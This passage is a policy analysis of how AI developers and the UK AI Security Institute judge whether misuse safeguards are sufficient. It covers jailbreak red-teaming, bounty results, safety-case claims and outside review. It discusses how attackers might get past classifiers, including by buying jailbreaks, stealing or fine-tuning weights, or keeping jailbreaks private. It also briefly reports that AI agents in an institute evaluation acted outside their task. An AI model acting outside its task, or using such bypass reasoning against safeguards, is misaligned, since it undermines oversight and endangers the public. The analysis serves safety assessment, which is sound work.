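Developers also weaken safeguards deliberately, usually because the safeguards block too many legitimate requests. Anthropic did this when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026. Before the change, Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research. Its announcement has no figures for this check or for how well the new classifier resists jailbreaks.

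The change was probably reasonable, given how broad the first classifier was. But the hypothetical developer's safety case relies mainly on the developer's own commitment to support the claim that the safeguards will stay in place or improve. A company under pressure from frustrated customers has a reason to loosen the safeguards. It would be safer to treat every loosening as a new release and apply the first policy again, with a red-team test of the new version.

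A reassessment also needs to cover the model that answers blocked requests. When Fable 5 returned in July, blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. By August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less useful than Fable 5 to someone with harmful aims in biology. But such a replacement can change what an attacker gets even if the classifier stays the same, and a test that only counts blocked requests would not detect the change.

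### Openly released weights

Step 4 is poorly suited to models whose weights are published. The developer can keep testing such a model but, as AISI notes, permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards, control access or withdraw the model. Some users choose open-weight models because no provider can change or discontinue them.

Only the first of the hypothetical developer's three policies still works as intended. The forecast also has to cover far more than a month, because the copies will remain available as attack methods improve. The developer should base its estimate on the model without safeguards, since attackers can remove them.

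AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* discusses what developers can do instead. It rates two measures among the most important, though it calls the ratings its technical researchers' best guesses.

One defence is to filter harmful material out of the training data. In research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training.

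The other is a full-access audit before release, in which auditors get the weights and fine-tune the model to be as harmful as they can make it. This gives a much better estimate of the worst case than sending the model questions. It is the appropriate test for an open-weight model because attackers will also be able to fine-tune it.

AISI also suggests releasing a model in stages and monitoring its effects at each stage. A developer could first offer the model only through its own service, where it can still patch the safeguards and ban users, and publish the weights later if it finds no serious problems. This would make step 4 useful while the weights stayed private. A staged release would not reveal everything people might do with the weights, so the developer would still need the audit.

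If a problem appears after the weights are public, the developer can stop further downloads and offer a safer replacement. AISI expects these steps to slow the model's spread and help make it obsolete. They would probably work better on ordinary users than on attackers, who have good reason to keep the old version. For high-risk systems, AISI also lists the option of not publishing the weights.

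## Deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient

In step 5, the developer decides whether its evidence and its plan for reassessment are sufficient. UK AISI recommends that the developer justify its decision in writing. The justification should address both whether the safeguards meet the requirements now and whether they will continue to meet them. The developer needs both good evidence and a good plan, so strong red-team results would not be enough without a plan for retesting.

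### What the justification must contain

A justification of this kind needs the requirements, the safeguards, the evidence, the reassessment plan, and an argument for why the evidence is enough for the requirements. Developers can easily leave out the argument. Suppose a company reports a 98% block rate, 1,000 hours of red teaming and a bounty programme. A reader can't tell whether the safeguards passed, because the company hasn't said what block rate it needed or what it would have done if the red team had found a jailbreak after 900 hours.

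UK AISI introduced the example safety case in May 2025 as one way to decide which measures of effectiveness developers should use and what thresholds they could set on them for a given level of risk. A developer could also argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards, or that society has become resilient enough to cope with the misuse.

### The claims in the example safety case

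In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the justification is a tree of claims. The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not increase risk from a class of harms above the threshold, T. Three claims support it:

- **C1:** The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, help along that route will not take the risk above T.
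- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place or improve.

Elsewhere, the paper words C0 differently, saying that the assistant must not "pose" risk above T. The difference can change whether the assistant passes. In the earlier worked example, safeguards that add a third of a day to each request leave a total risk of 0.42, of which the assistant adds 0.21. If T is 0.3, the assistant passes when T limits the added risk but fails when T limits the total. A developer should specify which risk T limits.

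Most of the argument is under C2. The table lists the evidence for each of the lower claims, with C1 and C3 for comparison.

| Claim | Evidence the hypothetical developer offers | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Only one route matters. | Experts' assessment of dangerous-capability tests | Tests, interpreted by experts |
| C2.1. The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month. | Its three policies | A promise |
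| C2.2.1.2. The test requests represent what attackers would ask. | Expert assessment | Expert judgement only |
| C2.2.1.3. The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. | Only the patching schedule differs, and experts think novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. | A checkable fact and expert judgement |
| C2.2.1.4. The red teamers are more competent than novices, with enough resources and good incentives. | Credentials, pay, access to information, no shares in the company, and no training on their attacks beyond normal patching | Records that a reviewer can check |
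| C2.2.1.5. The model behaves in tests as it will in use. | Arguments that rare misbehaviour, poisoned training data and faked good behaviour are implausible | Mostly reasoning |
| C2.2.2. The developer doesn't overstate the time that bans cost attackers. | A separate red team, with expert estimates for illegal methods | A test and expert judgement |
| C2.2.3. The uplift model doesn't understate the current risk. | Expert assessment of its assumptions and inputs | Expert judgement only |
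| C2.2.4. The simulation doesn't understate the risk after a sudden failure. | Expert assessment | Expert judgement only |
| C3. The safeguards will stay in place. | The developer's commitments, and the view that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them | A promise and a judgement |

Three of these claims rest only on expert judgement, and all three strongly affect the final risk estimate. If the experts are wrong about the number of attempts or the damage per attempt, the estimate could be several times too low, even if the red team did its work well. A developer could make the experts' judgement easier to check by asking several specialists separately and recording their ranges and reasons before the specialists see the red-team results.

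The remaining claim, C2.3, is that the risk forecast for the next month is below T, so that correcting a problem within a month keeps the risk below T. The paper treats this as following from the definition of the threshold, but a definition can't establish what the forecast is. The developer has to run the uplift model and the simulation to find out, so a real safety case should report the forecast here as a number, with its uncertainty.

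The evidence for C3 also looks too optimistic. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, and criminals and foreign governments have reasons to steal the weights. The Principles leave theft to other guidance, but a developer still has to consider it in the final decision.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made a real decision of this kind in the month the example safety case appeared. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic hadn't determined whether Claude Opus 4 could give that much help but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. The new classifiers covered only biological weapons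 at first.

Anthropic's policy requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic chose this qualitative standard because it thought nobody could yet estimate the risk from solid real-world statistics, and it acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. The institute's co-authored method, by contrast, depends on comparing an estimate of the risk with a threshold.

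The main red-team evidence came from the public challenge on chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the first question, four answered all eight. Each of them needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. (HackerOne gives 339 as the number who took part at all, so the success rate among all participants is uncertain.)

Those people had attacked earlier classifiers, and Anthropic warned that the ones it deployed might be easier to beat because they were smaller and had a lower target for false refusals. Claim C2.2.1.3 in the example safety case is meant to rule this out. Anthropic tested both the older system and the release candidate on successful attacks from an earlier bounty. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming, blocked 93.1%, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. This is reasonable evidence that the new classifiers were better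 at stopping old attacks, but weaker evidence about how they would handle attacks designed for them.

Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make the model less useful. Across the eight questions in the challenge, successful answers earned about 69% of the marks that a model without safeguards earned, and on one question they earned slightly more. Participants moved on once an answer passed, so they might have reached higher scores with more work.

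Anthropic tested the usefulness of one jailbreak more directly in a small experiment. It gave 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The people with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only internet search, and those with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations, so the jailbreak may have helped somewhat without the results showing it.

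The last main piece of evidence was how quickly Anthropic could repair its safeguards. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-team data, the success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could take days. False refusals on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

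From all this, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. The public report gives no calculation for this figure. Whether it is low enough depends on how attackers work. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use only three a day. If the jailbreak works one day in ten, the project takes 200 days instead of 20. But an attacker who can ask all 60 questions at once needs the jailbreak to work on only one day. After consulting experts, Anthropic judged that attackers would need repeated advice over weeks or months, but acknowledged that it could be wrong.

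Anthropic also considered attackers who find a jailbreak themselves, buy one, exploit a trusted customer's account or steal the weights, and judged each less likely. It concluded that the safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. The public report doesn't name the institute among the outside testers, although the company later said the institute had tested these safeguards and found weaknesses before and after release. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much those findings influenced the decision.

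### OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI prepares a safeguards report for a model that crosses one of its capability thresholds, according to a comparison of safety frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The report covers the routes to severe harm, the measures against them, how well those measures work and the risk that remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The safeguards and assessment methods listed in OpenAI's framework are only illustrative.

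In August 2025, OpenAI applied this to GPT-5, which it treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It relied on training the model to refuse or answer safely, classifiers that monitored conversations, and action against accounts. The institute's tests were part of the published evidence, and OpenAI used the institute's reports to strengthen the system. OpenAI released the model even though universal jailbreaks were still possible, so its standard can't have been that none existed.

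GPT-5.6 was a harder case, because the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI took measures against the reported attacks and argued that its aim was to make such attacks slow and difficult. That argument would have been stronger if the institute had needed much longer to find a jailbreak in a final round.

The published red-team evidence was better for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI rated Critical in cyber, because the private testers found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. The institute's contributions to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. The Safety Advisory Group couldn't learn from either how hard it would be for a malicious user to get past the classifiers. The institute's hacking tests, published in December as *Cyber Testing of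 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), don't measure this either, because the testers switched the cyber safeguards off.

### Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because it considered models of this class a significant risk. It released Fable 5 to the public in June with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the company's standard, which is that the safeguards should make the model's risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.

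This resembles the aim in the example safety case, where safeguards reduce the risk to about that of a less capable model. At launch, flagged cyber requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as that model on hacking tests. When the classifiers flag an attacker's request, the attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give.

Anthropic had changed the baseline since the previous year, though. For Opus 4, it had defined harm as what advanced AI adds to the tools attackers had in 2023. For Fable 5, it compared the risk with that of other current models. If those models are already too dangerous, a new model can match them and still be too dangerous, and the comparison becomes less demanding with each release.

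Anthropic reported that the American government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. By contrast, the institute had found one in every system it tested up to December 2025. Anthropic didn't say how many of those hours were the institute's or what the institute itself concluded. SC Media reports that a public bounty, with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks.

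Three days after release, the US government imposed export controls that effectively overruled this decision. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases if the same standard were applied to everyone.

Anthropic set a wider safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. If "critical" means the same here as in Anthropic's draft severity scale, this statement is weaker than the one about Fable 5. Critical is the highest level on that scale, so the statement could be true even if there were a jailbreak rated High, the next level down.

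### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework has separate stages for assessing risk before mitigation, reducing it, assessing what remains and deciding whether to accept it. ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, reports that a corporate governance body must approve a safety case before a model with critical capabilities becomes generally available. Google DeepMind's research paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the purpose of such a case is to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low".

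The 2025 decision on Gemini 2.5 Pro depended on the model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model didn't reach Google DeepMind's critical levels for weapons or hacking. But it reached an alert threshold for hacking, so the company tested more often and sped up its work on mitigations. This reasoning resembles the argument that a model isn't capable enough to need a safeguards case, and its strength depends on the capability tests. Evidence that the model resists jailbreaks would add little to it. The account includes no safeguard test by the UK AI Security Institute.

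Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Report* on Gemini 3 Pro also uses critical levels, at which a model may pose heightened risk without mitigation. In December 2025, the company expanded its partnership with the institute through an agreement on safety and security research (Google DeepMind, 2025). The agreement is not evidence that any model's safeguards are sufficient.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critic's post on a forum for effective altruists, compares what AI companies published about biological misuse. According to the critic, OpenAI and especially Anthropic provided decent evidence that their safeguards are robust, but neither published a complete and valid safety case, and Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about safeguards. That omission is a serious weakness if Google DeepMind's capability tests turn out to be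 wrong, because outsiders would have nothing else to rely on.

### Documented use of the Principles

No developer is known to have filled in the Template. Some may have used it privately, since UK AISI designed it to be light and asked companies to share their experience. The clearest documented use of all five steps is the example safety case, whose sections explicitly follow them. But institute staff helped write it, and the developer it describes is hypothetical.

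Anthropic's ASL-3 report looks a lot like the five steps:

| Step in the Principles | Corresponding part of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | The ASL-3 standard and the threat model |
| 2. Establish a safeguards plan | "Safeguards Plan" |
| 3. Document the evidence | Analysis of the safeguards' effectiveness |
| 4. Plan regular assessment | Ongoing assessment, with a review at least once a year |
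| 5. Decide on sufficiency | Overall sufficiency, in a redacted public version |

This isn't evidence that Anthropic followed the Principles, which its report doesn't mention. Anthropic wrote the report to meet an obligation in its own policy and organised the detailed findings around that policy's criteria. UK AISI also consulted developers when it wrote the Principles, so companies may have influenced the guidance as much as it influenced them. Similar headings are even weaker evidence in other cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, puts threat modelling alongside its safeguards, but almost any careful account of misuse would cover both.

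Better evidence would come from a developer citing the Principles, publishing its answers to the Template or describing a decision that the guidance changed. Until one does, the guidance may still help reviewers, but nobody can say how well it works for the companies it was written for.

### The missing pass mark

The Principles don't specify how hard safeguards must be to break, which is a fair criticism. A company could document everything carefully, conclude that its safeguards are sufficient even though someone could jailbreak them in ten minutes, and still have followed the Principles.

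One reply is that no single threshold would suit every harm. Delaying an attacker by ten hours may be plenty for a minor fraud but far too little for a biological weapon. The measurements are also immature. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) avoids recommending an ideal combination of safeguards because measuring their resilience to new attacks is still an active area of research.

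These are good reasons for the institute not to impose one number on everyone, but much weaker reasons for a developer not to set its own. Anthropic's policy required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. In its public report, Anthropic lists what it will monitor and promises corrective action within 30 days of learning about a material change, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold for one. It could have used its own estimate, for instance by promising to restrict the model if public universal jailbreaks worked on more than 20 days in any 100.

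GovAI has outlined a middle course. Evaluators would combine results on different parts of the system into "safeguard levels" and judge whether a level is adequate against a given threat actor. Requirements would also become stricter as a model's biological uplift increased. Standards could then differ between harms, and companies' claims would be easier to compare. Someone would still have to decide what each level requires, and GovAI describes its framework as preliminary.

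The events of 2026 show how much the missing standard matters. The US government acted against Fable 5 over a technique that Anthropic considered minor, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after testers had found universal jailbreaks in every round. The difference may have been justified, for example by the two models' abilities or the repairs OpenAI had made, but neither company had an agreed threshold to check beforehand. Anthropic complained that AI developers and governments have no common scale for rating jailbreaks like the one software security has for rating flaws.

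### The developer as its own judge

The people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient work for the company that wants to release the model, so they have an interest in finding the evidence sufficient, especially when a competitor is about to release something similar. At Anthropic, under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made this decision.

In the developer's defence, it knows its system best, and an outsider with less information could easily make a worse decision. Companies also sometimes decide against their immediate commercial interest, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. UK AISI recommends that developers share their justification for critique, which is meant to reduce commercial bias while leaving the decision to them.

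The bias is harder to remove when the developer also decides what counts as a failure. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak, arguing that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. The distinction is reasonable, because a model can discuss explosives without helping anyone make them. But a company can also use it to dismiss a real failure, particularly if it keeps the grading criteria to itself. Defining failure in the requirement before testing would make that harder.

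### Releasing a model with a known jailbreak

Anthropic's classifiers, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.6 all reached the public after testers had found effective ways around some version of their safeguards. Before these cases, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had described the shortcomings that the two governments found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet as alarming.

Developers reply that a jailbreak found in testing is a reason to repair the system, and that the released version may no longer have the weakness. This is correct but incomplete. If every such finding prevented a release, companies would have less reason to invite skilled testers. A system can also keep risk below a required threshold even if some jailbreaks succeed, because a brief failure may add little risk when an attack takes months.

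Only another round of testing by the same team can show whether patching the reported attack has made the next one harder to find. If the next jailbreak also takes just a few hours to find, the developer can't reasonably assume that attackers won't find one, so it should base its decision on how much harm they could do between a jailbreak's discovery and its repair.

### Whether raising the attacker's costs is enough

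Disputes over thresholds are often about whether safeguards can be sufficient if people can break them with enough effort. Anthropic argues that they can. It doubts that any provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make narrow jailbreaks unimportant and universal ones very difficult to develop. It also monitors for successful attacks and keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to help detect them. An attacker then has to find a jailbreak, avoid detection and finish the work before the company fixes the weakness.

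The uplift model supports this argument under certain conditions. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the assistant would save, a rational attacker won't bother. Many attackers also give up early. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse a model, and that 90 would spend up to 10 hours looking for a jailbreak, nine up to 40 and one up to 500. Safeguards that take 50 hours to break would stop 99 of them.

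Safeguards that stop 99 out of 100 attackers may reduce the damage by much less than 99%, because the most persistent attacker is probably also the most dangerous. If that person would do 100 times as much damage as each of the others, the safeguards reduce the total from 199 units to 100, or by about half. And if that person posts the jailbreak online, the other 99 can use it until the developer responds, without having to find one themselves.

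Attackers can also pay others to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 bounty offered at most $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The novice in the example safety case could outbid that with a budget of just under $30,000. The Fable 5 bounty is stronger evidence, but still limited. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours. At $100 an hour, one jailbreak would cost about $33,000, slightly more than the novice has but easily affordable for an organised group.

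Making misuse harder or more expensive can therefore be enough when causing the harm takes a long time, attackers need many answers and the developer can quickly detect and fix a shared jailbreak, but not when a few answers are sufficient or a well-funded attacker can keep a jailbreak private. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its protection was weaker against threats that need little guidance, which it considered less likely. For those harms, a developer has to limit who can use the model or show that even someone who gets past the safeguards can't obtain the dangerous answers, for example because the model never learned them.

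## Having outsiders check the evidence and the decision

The Principles rely mainly on outsiders to check a developer's judgment of its own safeguards. In step 3, third parties can gather evidence themselves, for example by running a red team, or assess what the developer has gathered. In step 5, they can criticise the final justification. UK AISI calls the outside work in step 3 important, but says only that it sees value in the step 5 review. A developer could therefore follow the guidance fairly closely by hiring an outside red team, without letting any outsider see how it used the results.

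Relying on a red team alone would leave a large gap, because a red team knows only what happened in its own test. It can't tell whether the developer ran four other tests and left out the worst one, or whether the developer estimated the risk by assuming that attackers give up sooner than they really do.

### What each task needs

The Principles' three tasks for outsiders need different things from the developer. The times in this table are rough judgements.

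| Task | Access | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The system planned for release, versions with some safeguards switched off, and the written requirement | Weeks, ending early enough for repairs and a retest | Freedom to choose the attacks and report a failure |
| Assessing the developer's evidence | Full logs, the grading rules and a list of every test, including abandoned ones | Days to weeks | Freedom to choose which records to check |
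| Criticising the justification | The whole argument, including the risk estimate and the threshold | Days to weeks, before the release decision | No stake in the release, and the right to disagree in public |

Gathering evidence is the hardest step to fit in before a release. Suppose a red team needs two weeks to test a system, the developer needs one week to fix the problems the team finds, and the retest takes another two weeks. The red team must then have the system five weeks before release. If it gets the system 17 days late, it can finish the first test but not the retest.

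A reviewer can check existing evidence with fairly little work, provided the reviewer picks the sample. Suppose a developer has graded 2,000 attacks as failures, but 60 of them actually succeeded. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 2,000 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. If the developer picks the 100, the check is almost worthless. Even a random sample will probably miss rare mistakes. If only two attacks were wrongly graded, the chance of finding either is about 10%, and one of them could be a universal jailbreak. The reviewer should therefore also read the attempts that came closest to succeeding.

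How much independence matters depends on what the outsiders report. A red-teaming company paid by the developer probably wants to be hired again. If it reports a jailbreak, this conflict of interest hardly matters, because others can check that the jailbreak works. If it reports that it found nothing, readers have to trust that it tried hard. Independence matters even more for a critique of the justification, because a critique is a judgement that readers can't check by repeating a test.

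### Secrets and redactions

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A competitor could copy the design of a classifier, and an attacker could use a list of its known weaknesses. UK AISI allows developers to show different details to different parties. This works well for gathering evidence, because a red team can attack a classifier without knowing how the developer trained it.

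The final reviewer has to judge whether the weaknesses the developer knows about are serious, and can't do this from a summary that leaves them out. At least one outside reviewer should therefore see everything, perhaps on the developer's premises. A government body has some advantages in this role because it doesn't compete with the developer and can ask security agencies what real attackers are trying to do.

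The public version has a different problem, because a company can redact weak evidence as easily as dangerous details. In November 2026, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript he published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That evidence wasn't about misuse safeguards, and the redactions may have been justified, but outsiders can't tell whether redactions of this kind are justified.

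If the published version is redacted, a reviewer who has read the full version can partly make up for this by stating publicly whether the missing parts support the conclusion. The developer should also give a reason for each redaction, such as "removed because it describes a working attack."

### The institute's position

The UK AI Security Institute is unusually well qualified to review safeguards. It has broken many of them, it helped write the example safety case, and developers have given it access that few other outsiders get. But it has no power to demand that access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, describes the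 institute's role as understanding dangerous capabilities and advising the government about them.

If the institute found a serious weakness the day before a launch, it could tell the developer and ministers, but it could not delay the launch. Developers' own accounts suggest they usually act on the institute's findings, but they decide which fixes are enough.

Another, less obvious problem is that an institute that needs a company's goodwill to get access to the company's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. This incentive exists whether or not the institute has ever acted on it, and it is strongest in the final review, where the institute might have to say publicly that the company should not have released its product.

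Doubts about the institute's access to models arose soon after it was founded. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, developers agreed to have their models tested before release. Computer Weekly later reported that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to unreleased models. The committee asked the government to list the models tested and any changes their developers had made as a result.

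### The loss of access in September 2026

The weakness of voluntary access became much clearer in September 2026. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

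Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared. But if the reports are right, the institute lost its early access because of another government's decision, and the companies may have been willing to cooperate.

The American government soon changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give the institute early access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. In December the institute published hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. An outsider could not have run those tests without OpenAI's help, so cooperation with the company was clearly working again by then.

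Seventeen days would be enough to prevent the retest in the five-week schedule above. The institute can also attack a model after release, as any member of the public can, but that is too late to influence the release decision. Without the developer's help, the testers may also lose their accounts or be unable to see which safeguard stopped them.

### The pause in testing

During part of the same period, a problem in its own evaluations left the institute short of testing capacity. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had acted outside their task, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most evaluation activity that week. The institute had first tightened controls on internet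 access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them.

The pause applied to tests of what models can do, so it isn't clear how much it slowed the work on safeguards. But several of the institute's teams had worked on the security changes, and staff can't look for jailbreaks while they are rebuilding a test environment. A developer that relies on one outside reviewer should have a second available, since even a willing reviewer may have to stop.

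### What Parliament's committee recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It praised the institute's work as invaluable and then listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. Several of them match things the Principles leave to a developer's discretion:

| Gap identified by the committee | What a developer following the Principles can do now |
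|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Choose its own requirement |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Decide which outsiders see the system, and when |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Choose its own reviewer, or skip the final review |
| No safety evidence required before release | Release first and publish the evidence later, or never |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Release the model even if a reviewer objects |

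The committee made recommendations on every gap. It also wanted AI developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, one of five approaches it thought the country might need to combine. It argued mainly that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide how much risk society accepts. This goes well beyond the Principles, which leave the decision to the developer.

Even with access and verification, the institute couldn't say whether a model had passed without the missing definition of acceptable risk. A power to halt deployment would be even harder to use fairly without that threshold, as the dispute over Fable 5 in June showed.

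Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had reached a similar view two months earlier, calling for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

### The directors' letter and the government's response

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who published their letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they called this highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there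 is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems.

The passages Burnham read to MPs are about AI systems that help build their successors, which is a different danger from misuse, so the letter is weak evidence about classifiers or identity checks. But the warning about more powerful systems does apply to step 5, where a developer has to argue that its safeguards will keep working. If the institute's own directors know of no reliable proof of this kind, a reviewer should be suspicious of any justification that applies this year's red-team results to next year's model.

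Burnham responded on 30 November with four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. He told MPs that these experts could work inside the AI companies. This would help with secrecy and might let reviewers see problems months before a release. But reviewers who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, so it would be sensible to rotate them and have them report to someone outside the company.

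Another principle includes keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors, which is the purpose of misuse safeguards. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also mentions £500 million from the Budget for cyber defence, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

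The measures the government announced are still voluntary. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a legal right of access or a power to stop a release, the two missing powers that matter most to the institute as a reviewer.

### What the law requires elsewhere

Other governments have begun to require some of this evidence. The EU has gone furthest, through its AI Act (2024) and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. In the United States, the states have acted first. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The dates for New York are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE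 Act* (2026).

| Law | What a large developer must produce | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Documented adversarial tests and, for companies that sign the code, a report to the EU's AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards | Signatories normally have to use independent evaluators, and the European Commission can evaluate a model itself. |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model | The developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it need not use any. |
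| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | An annual independent audit from 2028 |

The European rules come closest to steps 3 and 5 of the Principles. Under the code, safeguards should hold up against attacks such as jailbreaking. A signatory can do without independent evaluators only in certain cases, for example if it has looked for qualified ones and found none. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power the British institute lacks.

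California's law is useful mainly to people reading the evidence. A company that redacts its published documents has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Someone who later doubts a redaction could at least ask for the full text.

None of these laws specifies how many hours safeguards must withstand attack, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework is weak. Yearly audits are also infrequent for safeguards that change so quickly. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers at least twice within three months of its launch, so an audit of them in June would have been out of date by September.

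### Voluntary cooperation or compulsion

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can point to the dozens of vulnerabilities that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, the institute has found through tests before release. The companies' engineers also worked closely with the institute's testers. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to require its engineers to be helpful. A company that feels threatened might supply only what the law lists and have its lawyers answer the questions.

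The science also changes quickly. If Parliament had written a test into law in 2024, it would probably have chosen something like the block rate on a fixed set of harmful questions, which turned out to be poor evidence about attackers who adapt. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. The UK could make testing a condition of selling to British customers, but a company might respond by releasing its model later in the UK or not at all.

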